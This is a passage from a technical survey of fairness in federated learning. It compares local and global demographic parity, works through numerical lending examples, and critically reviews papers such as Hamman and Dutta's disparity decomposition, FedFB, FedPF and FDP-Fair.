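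Let η be an applicant's repayment probability, π_A group A's share of all applicants, and π_A,c the share who are both in group A and at lender c. For demographic parity, the rule is:

- in group A at lender c, approve if η > 1/2 + λ/(2π_A) + μ_c/(2π_A,c);
- in group B at lender c, approve if η > 1/2 − λ/(2π_B) − μ_c/(2π_B,c).

The multiplier λ on the global gap is the same for all lenders, and each lender has its own multiplier μ_c on its local gap. Either multiplier can be negative, depending on which group the rule would otherwise favor.

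Suppose that, for the lenders with different customers, applicants' repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 at lender 1 and from 0 to 0.8 at lender 2 in every group, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the lenders satisfy local parity, but the global gap is 20 points and the error rate is 28.75%.

| Requirement | Cutoffs at lender 1 (A, B) | Cutoffs at lender 2 (A, B) | Extra error (points) |
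|---|---|---|---|
| Local parity only | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Global parity only | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1.25 |

With the same base rates and perfect knowledge, global parity alone would cost 8 points and both kinds together 10.

The rule that satisfies both kinds of parity uses the same cutoff for both groups at each lender. The shared multiplier, λ = 0.125, raises group A's cutoff to 0.625 and lowers group B's to 0.375 at both lenders. The local multipliers then move both cutoffs to 0.6 at lender 1 and 0.4 at lender 2. The rule therefore avoids the legal problem of separate cutoffs by race, but lender 1 refuses an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying while lender 2 approves one with a 45% chance.

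*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to decisions with more than two outcomes and to rules that do not use group membership. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also covers more than two outcomes, and estimates the smallest loss of accuracy needed to meet given limits on both kinds of fairness. In experiments, its method lost less accuracy than earlier methods that reached comparable fairness.

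### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Real data usually mix the two situations. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, separate them with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. With group Z and prediction Ŷ, the global disparity is

I(Z; Ŷ) = Σ Pr(z, ŷ) · log₂ [ Pr(z, ŷ) / (Pr(z) · Pr(ŷ)) ],

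where the sum runs over every combination of group and prediction. The global disparity is zero exactly when global parity holds. With two groups of equal size, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the prediction always gives away the person's group.

The local disparity, I(Z; Ŷ | S), is the same quantity calculated within each client S, then averaged across clients in proportion to their number of records. It is zero only if parity holds at every client.

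When the two lenders have different customers, the perfect classifier's 24-point global gap corresponds to 0.042 bits of mutual information between group and prediction. When the base rates are opposite, its 30-point local gaps correspond to 0.067 bits.

Hamman and Dutta divide these disparities into three parts:

- Unique disparity is what the prediction reveals about a person's group that the client does not.
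- Redundant disparity is what the prediction and the client both reveal.
- Masked disparity is what only the prediction and the client together reveal.

None of the parts can be negative, and they add up as follows:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Hamman and Dutta calculate the unique disparity as the lowest local disparity among all distributions that keep the observed relationships between group and prediction and between group and client. Subtracting it from the global and local disparities gives the redundant and masked disparities, respectively.

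They illustrate each part with a loan model at two clients. Men and women are equally numerous overall.

| Loan example | Global (bits) | Local (bits) | Type of disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client has the same mix of men and women, and the model approves every man and no woman | 1 | 1 | Unique |
| One client has 90% men and the other 90% women, and the model approves everyone at the first client and nobody at the second | 0.53 | 0 | Redundant |
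| Each client has the same mix of men and women, and the model approves only men at one client and only women at the other | 0 | 1 | Masked |

In the redundant example, the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women, so the parity gap is 80 percentage points. An approved person is a man with 90% probability. That leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about gender, so the prediction reveals 0.53 bits.

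The disparity of the lenders with different customers is entirely redundant, and that of the lenders with opposite base rates is entirely masked.

### When one kind of parity implies the other

Hamman and Dutta state four theorems:

1. If redundant disparity is above zero, the model violates global parity, even if it satisfies local parity.
2. If masked disparity is above zero, the model violates local parity, even if it satisfies global parity.
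3. If local disparity is zero, global disparity is zero if and only if redundant disparity is zero. Redundant disparity is always zero when every client has the same mix of groups.
4. Local disparity is less than global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. Masked disparity is always zero when, among people with the same prediction, the client reveals nothing about their group.

Most of this follows directly from the two sums. The condition on the mix of groups is more useful, because a federation can check it before training. If every client has the same mix, as the lenders with opposite base rates do, local parity guarantees global parity.

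Clients usually cannot change who applies to them, so Hamman and Dutta give another condition. Redundant disparity is also zero if every client has the same rate of positive predictions and there is no masked disparity. For the lenders with different customers, this means r₁ = r₂, which raises the minimum error to 15%.

The "only if" half of Theorem 4 is wrong. By the two sums, local disparity is below global disparity whenever masked disparity is below redundant disparity, even if masked disparity is not zero. In one of Hamman and Dutta's experiments, masked disparity was 0.026 bits, but local disparity (0.026 bits) was below global disparity (0.034 bits).

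The theorem's condition for zero masked disparity is also less helpful than it looks, because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. If global parity holds and the client gives no information about a person's group beyond what the prediction gives, then the prediction and client together give no information about the group, so local parity must already hold.

### The best attainable accuracy

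Hamman and Dutta also give a method for calculating the highest accuracy possible under limits on both disparities. The clients first add up how many people they have with each combination of group, client and true label. With two groups, two clients and two labels, there are eight combinations. The method then chooses what share of each combination gets a positive prediction, so that

- the error rate is as low as possible,
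- the global disparity is at most ε_g bits, and
- the local disparity is at most ε_l bits.

This is a convex program because the error rate is a weighted sum of the eight shares and, with the counts fixed, both disparities are convex functions of the shares. Any solution that no small change can improve is therefore optimal, and standard software can find one.

With both limits at zero, the program's maximum accuracy would be 85% for either pair of lenders. For the pair with different customers, it would be 88% with a limit only on global disparity. Both figures assume perfect knowledge of who will repay, because the program can set approvals separately for repayers and defaulters.

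For real data the ceiling can therefore be far too high. On Adult, global parity alone would allow an accuracy of 93.6%, but Hamman and Dutta reached only 84% to 87% with their trained models. For this dataset they therefore restrict the program to rules that start from a trained model's predictions and randomly change some of them, with different probabilities for men and women.

The results match the pattern in the two-lender examples. On synthetic data with mainly redundant disparity, relaxing the global limit raised the attainable accuracy, while relaxing the local limit made almost no difference. With mainly masked disparity, the local limit mattered more. With mainly unique disparity, both limits mattered about equally. When 90% of each synthetic client's people came from one group, no model with zero local and global disparity could be more than 64% accurate.

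Hamman and Dutta split the records of the Adult dataset so that most of the disparity was masked but some was redundant. Both limits then affected the attainable accuracy, though in a less regular way.

### Adult divided between two clients

Hamman and Dutta then trained a small neural network on Adult with federated averaging, dividing the records between two clients in three ways. They repeated the training with each client adding a penalty for violating parity on its own records. For scale, a model that predicted a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women in Adult would have a global disparity of 0.033 bits.

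| How the records are divided | Local | Global | Local, with penalty | Global, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of women at both clients | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, everyone else at the other | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

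The penalty cut both disparities by 83% when the clients had the same share of women. When one client had mostly women and the other mostly men, it raised both. Local disparity was already almost zero, so the penalty had little to correct, and it did not penalize the difference between clients.

When Hamman and Dutta divided the records by gender and income together, the penalty cut local disparity nearly in half, while global disparity rose by about a third. They conclude that the penalty made matters worse here too, which is true only of global disparity. They report no variation between runs, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

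Hamman and Dutta also tested two clients with equal numbers of records, varying the share of women at one of them from 10% to 66%. Without a parity requirement, accuracy stayed between 86.4% and 87.3%, and global disparity between 0.032 and 0.041 bits. The mix of groups mainly changed the makeup of the disparity, which was entirely unique when both clients had 33% women and had no unique part when one client had 10% or at least 60%.

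The three labels can mislead when read on their own. With 50% women at one client and 16% at the other, local and global disparity were almost equal, at 0.037 and 0.041 bits, but unique disparity, the part they share, was only 0.002 bits. It is small because it is the minimum local disparity over all the distributions that fit the pairwise relationships. When client and gender are strongly related, some of those distributions have almost no local disparity.

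The average over clients can also hide a large difference between them. In a test that moved high-earning men and low-earning women towards one client, the two clients had local disparities of 0.002 and 0.184 bits, and the average was 0.093. Hamman and Dutta suggest that a variant of their program could limit the largest local disparity instead of the average.

### The limit on combining locally fair models

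Local parity is attractive in practice because a client can enforce it with its own records. Each client could train a model that satisfies parity on its own population and share the finished model once. Together the models form an ensemble, which decides each application by averaging their approval probabilities.

In *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) prove that the global parity gap of such an ensemble can have a minimum above zero, whatever local gaps the clients allow. This can happen even if all clients have the same mix of groups and know their own populations exactly, so more data would not bring the gap to zero.

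The floor exists because each model satisfies parity for its own client's applicants, but the ensemble applies every model to all applicants. With two clients of equal size, the global gap is the average of four gaps, one for each model on each client's applicants. A gap is positive if it favors group A and negative if it favors group B, so gaps may cancel out, but they need not.

In Zeng, Chen and Lee's example, half of each client's applicants belong to each group. An applicant with score x repays with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), so the most accurate rule approves everyone with a score above zero. The scores follow normal distributions:

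- At client 1, both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70.
- At client 2, group A has a mean of 3 and group B a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

Client 1 already satisfies parity with a cutoff of zero for everyone. Client 2 needs a cutoff of 2 for group A and −2 for group B, and then approves 84% of each group.

| Model | Approved at client 1 (A, B) | Gap at client 1 (points) | Approved at client 2 (A, B) | Gap at client 2 (points) |
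|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by client 1 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 99.9%, 15.9% | +84.0 |
| Trained by client 2 | 48.9%, 51.1% | −2.3 | 84.1%, 84.1% | 0 |

The average of the four gaps is 20.4 points. Zeng, Chen and Lee give about 21 because their approximation ignores the small negative gap. Relaxing client 2's own parity requirement would only increase the gap.

The floor results from sharing the models. If each client used only its own model, parity would hold at both clients, and it would also hold overall because they have the same mix of groups. But a client with few records may want to use the other clients' models because its own is inaccurate.

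The general proof requires that the most accurate rules at two clients favor different groups, and that the ensemble, even with strict local limits, favors the same group as the most accurate overall rule. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example, client 1's rule favors neither group, and in simulations Zeng, Chen and Lee also found a floor when both clients' rules favored the same group.

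### What communication during training adds

With federated averaging, clients train one model by exchanging updates many times, and that model must satisfy parity at each client. If every client has the same mix of groups and the same number of records, the global gap is at most the average of the gaps the clients allow locally. So if the clients allow no local gap, the global gap is also zero, which the ensemble cannot always achieve.

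This theorem compares only the smallest gaps the two methods can reach. A constant classifier also has no gap, so the theorem does not show that the shared model is accurate. Zeng, Chen and Lee compared accuracy in two-client simulations, where training on pooled data gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity, followed by federated averaging and then the ensemble. The differences grew as the clients' mixes of groups diverged.

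Federated averaging with only local limits can also fail when the group mixes differ between clients. If one client has only group A and the other only group B, neither has two groups to compare, so the local limits have no effect and the model keeps whatever global gap it would have had without them. The lenders with different customers are close to this extreme case.

To close the gap, the server needs information about the groups from all clients. In each round of FedFB, Zeng, Chen and Lee's method, every client sends its model update along with a few numbers that summarize the model's losses for each group and label. The server adds these numbers up and uses the totals to adjust the weight of each group and label in the next round.

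This reveals more than sharing a finished model once. Encryption can hide the individual clients' numbers, and one version of FedFB rounds each number to 10 bits, but neither measure provides differential privacy.

The table gives results on the Adult dataset, which Zeng, Chen and Lee divided unevenly between two clients. They measured the gap as the largest difference between one group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, so it is smaller than the parity gap between men and women.

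| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging without parity | 82.9% | 15.3 |
| Ensemble of locally fair models | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| Federated averaging with local parity | 80.1% | 12.3 |
| FedFB | 80.4% | 2.8 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 81.4% | 1.0 |

On this dataset the ensemble was more accurate and closer to parity than federated averaging with local limits, the reverse of the result in the two-client simulations. It was also two points more accurate than FedFB, and its parity gap was only slightly larger. But over five runs the standard deviation of the gap was 2.8 points for the ensemble and 0.1 for FedFB, so a client that must keep its gap below a fixed limit would have more reason to choose FedFB.

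## Federated experiments: the accuracy cost as clients differ more

FedFB enforces parity while the clients train. Duan and colleagues instead train a shared model with no parity requirement and then change some of its predictions at random. On the Adult dataset, this removed most of the local and global parity gaps and lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.0%. In a test on skin images, which used equalized odds as the criterion, accuracy fell more when the proportion of men and women differed between clients.

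### Adjusting a finished model with a linear program

The method has four steps:

1. The clients train a model together by federated averaging.
2. Each client runs the finished model on its own records. For every combination of group and true label, it sends the server two figures: the share of its records with that combination, and the share that also have a correct prediction.
3. The server calculates, for each client, group and prediction, how often the client should keep the prediction and how often it should replace it.
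4. Each client changes its predictions at random with those probabilities.

Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B at one client. The client could approve 50% of each by refusing a random sixth of the group A applicants the model approves and approving a random sixth of the group B applicants the model refuses.

In step 3, the server maximizes accuracy while keeping the global gap and every local gap within chosen limits. Let z(y, j, a, c) be the probability that the final prediction is y when the model predicted j for a person in group a at client c. Let u(y, j, a, c) be the share of all people who are in that group at that client, have the prediction j and have the true label y. Then

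accuracy = Σ u(y, j, a, c) · z(y, j, a, c).

The gaps are also linear in the z values, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The server can later tighten or loosen the limits without retraining the model.

The result is the most accurate way to change the model's yes-or-no predictions, but it may not be the most accurate fair classifier, because the client changes decisions for random applicants rather than those closest to the cutoff. For the two lenders with different customers and uncertain repayment, satisfying both kinds of parity with the best cutoffs raised the error by 1.25 points. With random changes, lender 1 would refuse approved applicants who on average have a 75% chance of repaying, or lender 2 would approve refused applicants who on average have a 25% chance. Each change adds half a mistake on average, so the error would rise by 6.25 points,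 five times as much. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FedFACT, also object that the linear program does not reach the Bayes-optimal balance between accuracy and fairness.

### Adult with one very small client

Duan and colleagues divided the Adult dataset between two clients, one for people with a PhD and one for everyone else, and compared men with women. The table gives averages over five runs. The local gap is the average of the two clients' parity gaps. The last four rows show earlier methods that change the training itself.

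| Method | Parity enforced | Accuracy | Local gap (points) | Global gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | None | 84.5% | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| Linear program | Global | 81.0% | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear program | Local | 81.0% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Linear program | Both | 81.0% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| FCFL | Local | 79.5% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| FairFed | Global | 78.4% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Fair-FATE | Global | 79.7% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
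| EquiFL | Both | 77.0% | 5.3 | 3.9 |

With only global parity enforced, the local gap stayed at 15.5 points. Only about 1% of the people in Adult have a PhD, so their client has almost no effect on the global gap. If the local gap is an average that counts both clients equally, and the large client's gap was close to the global gap of 0.3 points, the gap among people with a PhD must have been about 31 points. By the same calculation, it was about 35 points before any adjustment.

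The size of that client also explains why accuracy was 81.0% in all three versions. Local parity at the large client is nearly the same as global parity, and changing predictions for 1% of people barely affects overall accuracy. Adult divided this way is therefore a weak test of how much accuracy is lost by requiring both kinds of parity. The local gap is also hard to measure, because the test data included only a fifth of each client's records, and so little more than 100 people with a PhD.

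The loss of 3.5 points is larger than the roughly two points that Dai and colleagues estimated for removing the whole gap on Adult. The two estimates start from different models, but changing predictions at random may account for some of the difference. The advantage over earlier methods is also uncertain, because Fair-FATE's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over the five runs, which is more than the difference in accuracy between it and the linear program.

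### Where the loss comes from on other data

Duan and colleagues used criteria that depend on the true label on two other datasets. One was a US survey, with a client for each of 50 states, from which the model predicts who has public health insurance. The other was 10,000 skin images with four types of diagnosis, divided among five clients by patients' age.

| Dataset and criterion | No requirement | Global only | Local only | Both |
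|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity by sex | 84.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Health insurance, equal opportunity by race | 77.8% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Skin images, equalized odds by sex | 75.4% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 69.4% |

For the skin images, the local requirement lowered accuracy by 5.9 points and the global one by only half a point. On the insurance data, enforcing only the global requirement reduced the national gap from 6.2 points to 0.1 but increased the average gap within states from 10.3 to 16.3.

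To test the effect of data heterogeneity, Duan and colleagues divided the skin images among five clients in three ways, varying how much the share of women differed between clients. They then tightened the limits on the local and global gaps from 30 points to 5. The gap is the largest difference, across the four types of diagnosis, between the shares of men and women whom the model diagnoses correctly.

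| Share of women at the five clients | Accuracy lost by tightening both limits | Accuracy lost by tightening the global limit when the local limit is already 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% at every client | 5.5% | 0% |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

These are percentages of the initial accuracy, not percentage points. The 5.5% in the first row is a loss of 4.5 points.

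The last column is consistent with the two-lender examples for demographic parity. When every client has the same mix of groups, the global limit adds nothing. For equalized odds, the mix also has to be the same among people with the same diagnosis. As the mixes differ more, local fairness guarantees less about the whole population, and the global limit starts to reduce accuracy.

The evidence for the total loss is weaker. The loss rose by 2.4 percentage points between the first two rows but by only 0.2 between the last two, although the clients differed far more in the last row. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and Duan and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. The average share of women across clients also rises from 40% to 50% in the last row, so the experiment changed two things at once. It supports the claim that fairness can reduce accuracy more when clients differ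 more, but it does not show how fast the loss grows, and it did not measure demographic parity.

### Noise on the group statistics

The shares that clients send in step 2 reveal something about their records, so Duan and colleagues repeated the Adult experiment with Laplace noise added to those shares, of width 1/(nε) for a client with n records.

| ε | Local gap (points) | Global gap (points) | Accuracy |
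|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.9 | 1.5 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 81.5% |
| Federated averaging without parity | 28.7 | 21.5 | 84.8% |

At ε = 0.05 the local gap was four times as large as without noise, but still about a quarter of what it was before the adjustment. Accuracy showed no trend. The noise affects only the probabilities with which clients change the underlying model's predictions, not the model itself. When those probabilities are slightly wrong, the groups' rates no longer match exactly, but the number of changed predictions stays about the same.

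The noise matters most for small clients. At ε = 0.05, the noise is 0.05 percentage points wide for a client with 40,000 records and 4 percentage points wide for one with 500. In this experiment, the small client's gap probably counts for half of the local average.

Duan and colleagues added noise only to the statistics, so the model updates and the finished model could still reveal individual records. The table therefore does not show how much accuracy is lost when federated learning is private. Even the statistics are less protected than the stated ε implies. A person with a correct prediction counts in two of the shares, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one, so the true ε is at least twice the stated value.

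### Drift towards the majority's rate

A model can satisfy parity at many different rates of positive predictions, and the rate determines which group gets most of the wrong predictions. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved that training for accuracy under parity favors the largest group's rate. If the features and group completely determine the label, and one group makes up more than half of the population, the most accurate classifier with exact parity gives every group positive predictions at the majority group's base rate.

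Adult follows this pattern, since its overall error under parity is lowest at the men's base rate of 31.0%.

The theorem also covers approximate parity. Let the majority's share be 1/2 + δ. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, each group's rate of positive predictions differs from the majority's base rate by at most

(1 + 1/(2δ)) × parity gap.

Men make up 67.3% of the people in the Adult dataset, so δ is 0.173 and the factor is 3.9. With a parity gap of one point, both sexes' rates must be within 3.9 points of 31.0%. If men made up only 51%, the factor would be 51 and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

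When labels are uncertain, the drift toward the large group's rate can be only partial. In the loan threshold example with groups of 80% and 20%, the best common rate under parity was 57.5%, close to but below the large group's original 62.5%. Lei and colleagues extend their theorem to uncertain labels under a condition on how the features relate to the label, but the loan example does not meet that condition.

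Lei and colleagues also ran federated experiments and report that the results support their theory. The drift toward the majority group's rate matters in a federation because the overall majority may be a minority at some clients. Suppose five clients of equal size have the Adult dataset's base rates and can predict every income perfectly. Four have 80% men and the fifth has 80% women. Men are the majority overall, so the most accurate shared model with demographic parity gives positive predictions to 31.0% of everyone. At the fifth client, this model is wrong about 19.7% of the women, for an overall error of 15.8%. If that client chose its own parity rule, it would give positive predictions to 11.3% of everyone, the women's base rate, and its error would be 3.9%.

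*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on this kind of loss. The bound depends on how unequal the group sizes are at a client and how far apart the groups' rates are. In the example, it is (80% − 20%) × 19.7, or 11.8 points. The loss arises even though the relationship between features, group and label is the same at every client, so the clients could share a model without conflict if they did not require parity.

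Their remedy is to train a shared model for accuracy alone, then have each client fit its own version to satisfy parity on its own records, with a penalty for moving far from the shared model. In tests that included photographs of faces, this gave better combinations of accuracy and local parity than a single shared model. Duan and colleagues' linear program similarly gives each client its own probabilities, but a strict limit on the global gap makes the clients' rates depend on one another again.

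The 2024 paper proposes a different remedy, training for the worst case over a range of group mixes close to the real one. This gives more weight to a group when the model does badly on it. If men and women in Adult had equal weight, the model would minimize the joint error, which is the same at every common rate between the two base rates, so accuracy would give no reason to prefer the men's rate.

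### Experiments that combine fairness, privacy and accuracy

Several studies have trained federated models under fairness and privacy requirements together. They use different measures of fairness and apply privacy at different points.

#### Noise on the gradients

*Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets limits on violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and the ratio of the groups' positive rates. Each client trained a fair model on its own records, then continued training with clipped gradients and normally distributed noise. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, comparing white and Black people.

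Adding noise raised the clients' accuracy, whereas private training usually lowers it. The noise also made the model's accuracy differ between races, when it had been the same without noise. Sun and colleagues explain that the noise weakened the fairness constraints, leaving the model freer to fit the labels.

The loan threshold example shows that noise could plausibly raise accuracy by loosening the parity requirement. The error is 30% under exact parity and 29.2% with a parity gap of 10 points, so noise that only loosened the requirement by that much would raise accuracy by 0.8 points. But this gain comes from failing to meet the fairness requirement, and a lender could get it without noise by choosing a looser limit.

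*PUFFLE* (2024) also applies private gradient descent in a federated setting, but uses a penalty where Sun and colleagues use limits. It adds a measure of demographic disparity to the training loss, calculated as the difference between how often the model gives a certain prediction to one group and how often it gives that prediction to everyone else. An earlier method without federated learning multiplied this penalty by a weight that stayed fixed throughout training.

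#### Noise on the group labels

*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) protects only each person's group membership. Before training, each client randomly changes some of the group labels, as LinkedIn does with its survey answers. With two groups, a label stays correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The clients then train under a limit on demographic parity or equalized odds, and the server raises the penalty when it finds a violation. This is a federated version of Jagielski and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor.

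Changing labels makes the groups look more alike. If the groups are the same size, the observed parity gap is the true gap multiplied by

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

A true gap of 24 points would appear as 11 points at ε = 1 and 1.2 points at ε = 0.1. With a limit of 10 points, the auditor would find no violation at any ε below about 0.89. FedPF gives a formula for the ε at which violations become undetectable, but in this example the result is negative, which would mean that no amount of privacy could hide the gap. The formula therefore contradicts FedPF's own description of how the noise works.

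An auditor who knows ε can correct the observed gap by dividing it by the same factor. The correction also multiplies the sampling error by about 2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, so it works only with many records. FedPF trains on the altered labels without this correction.

The table gives results on the Adult dataset, where the groups are defined by age. The unfairness measure ranges from 0 to 1, and each figure is the average of three runs.

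| ε | FedPF's unfairness | Lowest unfairness among four other methods | FedPF's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.711 | 0.656 | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.667 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.745 | 83.8% |
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.783 | 84.1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.827 | 84.5% |

In Sun and colleagues' results, another method was less unfair than FedPF at both of the strictest privacy settings, although they claim that FedPF was the least unfair of all the methods even under strict privacy. FedPF had a large advantage only from ε = 10 upwards. With two groups, a client at ε = 10 would change about one label in 22,000, which leaves almost no privacy. Most of the standard deviations were around 0.2, so the differences at ε = 1 and below may be due to chance.

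The unfairness values are also implausibly high for differences in positive rates between two broad age groups. They may instead be differences in true positive rates, or comparisons that include very small groups. FedPF's headline result, a reduction in unfairness of up to 42.9%, comes from a test on bank customers without privacy noise.

When Sun and colleagues enforced fairness and varied ε, the model's loss fell at first as privacy loosened, then rose again. They attribute the rise to generalization error, which is error on new people that does not show up in the training data. A simpler explanation is that looser privacy makes the group labels more accurate, so the server can enforce the fairness limit more effectively, and meeting that limit raises the loss.

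FedPF also includes an error bound that grows as the clients' data differ more. One of its terms is ΓT/N, where Γ measures how much the clients' gradients differ, T is the number of training rounds and N is the number of clients. Because this term shrinks as N grows, a larger federation may tolerate more variation between clients. The experiments used only six clients, and Sun and colleagues plan to test the prediction with 50 or more.

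#### Noise or encryption for whole updates

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measured fairness between clients, not between demographic groups. They considered a model fair if its accuracy and loss were similar at every client. They trained models on handwritten digits, clothing images, brain scans and credit card transactions, with both even and skewed splits of the data among 50 clients. To make performance more similar across clients, they used methods such as q-FedAvg, which gives extra weight to clients where the model does badly. The parameter q controls how much extra weight.

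Wasif and colleagues compared differential privacy with two cryptographic methods. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. When the data were skewed, both methods produced more even performance than differential privacy but needed more computation.

Part of this result follows from how the methods work. Encryption hides the updates but barely changes their values, so the model learns nearly the same thing as it would without protection. Differential privacy changes the values, which reduces accuracy unevenly. But only differential privacy also protects the finished model, so the comparison is between different kinds of protection.

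Wasif and colleagues also found that fairness could weaken privacy. At ε = 8, raising q lowered accuracy and let a simulated attacker extract somewhat more information. This is probably because the extra weight makes the model depend more on a few unusual clients, so their records are easier to detect.

Equal accuracy across clients implies little about demographic parity. For the two lenders with different customers, a classifier that is 100% accurate at both has a global parity gap of 24 points. Accuracy is also a poor measure for the credit card data, because only 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent and a model that never detects fraud is 99.8% accurate.

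#### Why the results point in different directions

The table compares the four studies that report how their results changed with privacy.

| Study | Fairness measure | What the privacy method protects | Reported effect of privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Local and global parity gaps | Group statistics sent after training | Wider gaps, no trend in accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Limits on parity, equalized odds and a ratio; accuracy by race | Gradients during training | Less equal accuracy between races, higher accuracy overall |
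| Sun and colleagues, FedPF | Parity or equalized odds | Group labels before training | Wider gaps, little change in accuracy |
| Wasif and colleagues | Differences in accuracy and loss between clients | Model updates during training | Less even performance and lower accuracy than with encryption |

Accuracy changes little in the first and third studies because the noise does not affect the information that predicts the label. Duan and colleagues add it after training, and FedPF alters only the group labels. In both, the noise mainly makes the fairness requirement harder to enforce. The other two studies add noise to what the model learns from, which normally lowers accuracy. In the 2023 study, however, accuracy rose overall because the noise also loosened fairness limits that had been lowering it.

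The effect of noise on the parity gap also depends on the starting model. As the experiments on private training showed, heavy noise can push a model without a parity requirement towards giving everyone the same prediction, which shrinks its gap. If the model already satisfies parity, its gap cannot shrink, and noise that disturbs the parity adjustment can only widen it. The same amount of noise can therefore appear to help fairness in one experiment and harm it in another.

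## FDP-Fair: one guarantee for parity, privacy and several servers

The FDP-Fair algorithm trains one classifier on records from several servers. It protects each server's records with differential privacy and keeps the parity gap close to a chosen limit. In *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, Gengyu Xue and Yi Yu prove an upper bound on its extra error. The bound separates four sources of error that the experiments in the previous section could not separate: learning from limited data, keeping that learning private, finding the right cutoffs for parity, and keeping that search private. The proof assumes that every server draws its records from the same population.

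### The setting

Each of S servers holds N records, and each record contains a person's group, label and d other features. The messages a server sends must be (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to its own records, and a central server combines them. The parity gap should be at most α.

Because all servers share one population, local and global parity are the same here. A classifier with a gap of 5 percentage points overall has the same gap in each server's population.

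FDP-Fair aims to approximate the fair Bayes-optimal classifier, which raises one group's cutoff and lowers the other's, as in the loan threshold example. To do this, the servers must estimate each group's share of the population, each person's repayment probability and the parameter τ, which determines how far the cutoffs move.

### The algorithm

Each server first splits its records into two halves.

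1. With the first half, each server estimates the groups' shares. It also estimates how common each combination of features is in a group, and how common it is among the group's repayers. It adds normally distributed noise to the shares and a random smooth surface to the other estimates, which cover every possible applicant at once. The central server averages these results, calculates repayment probabilities from them and sends those back.
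2. With the second half, each server finds every person's tipping point, the value of τ at which the decision about that person would change. It counts the tipping points in a tree of intervals, adds noise to each count and sends the counts.
3. The central server uses the counts to estimate the parity gap at many values of τ. It then adjusts the estimates so that the gap never rises as τ increases.
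4. If the estimated gap at τ = 0 is at most α, the central server leaves the cutoffs alone. Otherwise it chooses the τ closest to zero at which the estimated gap is within a small tolerance of α.

The method needs two rounds of messages because its second step uses the combined results of the first, although Xue and Yu describe the servers as not interacting. The second round does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each round uses different records.

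In the loan threshold example, the groups are the same size, so the cutoffs are 0.5 + τ in group A and 0.5 − τ in group B. An applicant in group A with a repayment probability of 0.6 and an applicant in group B with a probability of 0.4 both have a tipping point of 0.1. When τ passes 0.1, the lender stops approving the first and starts approving the second. The parity gap at any τ is therefore the share of group A with tipping points above τ minus the share of group B with tipping points below it.

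### Why the tree saves privacy budget

The tree covers values of τ from −1 to 1. With eight intervals it has three layers, which divide the range into halves, quarters and eighths. To count the tipping points in intervals 2 to 8, the central server adds the counts for interval 2, the quarter that contains intervals 3 and 4, and the half that contains intervals 5 to 8. It needs at most one count from each layer.

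A person's tipping point falls into one interval per layer, so replacing one record changes at most two counts in each layer. With 1,024 intervals, only 10 layers need protection.

Two simpler methods give noisier totals. If the server published a separate total for each of the 1,024 values of τ, one record could change nearly all of them. If it published only the counts for the smallest intervals, one record would change just two, but the central server would have to add up as many as 1,024 noisy counts. Ignoring constant factors, the noise in a total is √1,024, or 32, with either method and 10, the number of layers, with the tree. With about a million intervals, the figures would be 1,000 and 20.

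### Restoring monotonicity

The true gap never rises with τ, but noise can make the estimated gap rise. Suppose the estimated gaps at four successive values of τ are 20, 14, 16 and 9 points, and the allowed adjustment is 2 points. The algorithm starts with 20 + 2 = 22. At each later value, it takes the smaller of the previous result and the new estimate plus 2, so the results are 22, 16, 16 and 11.

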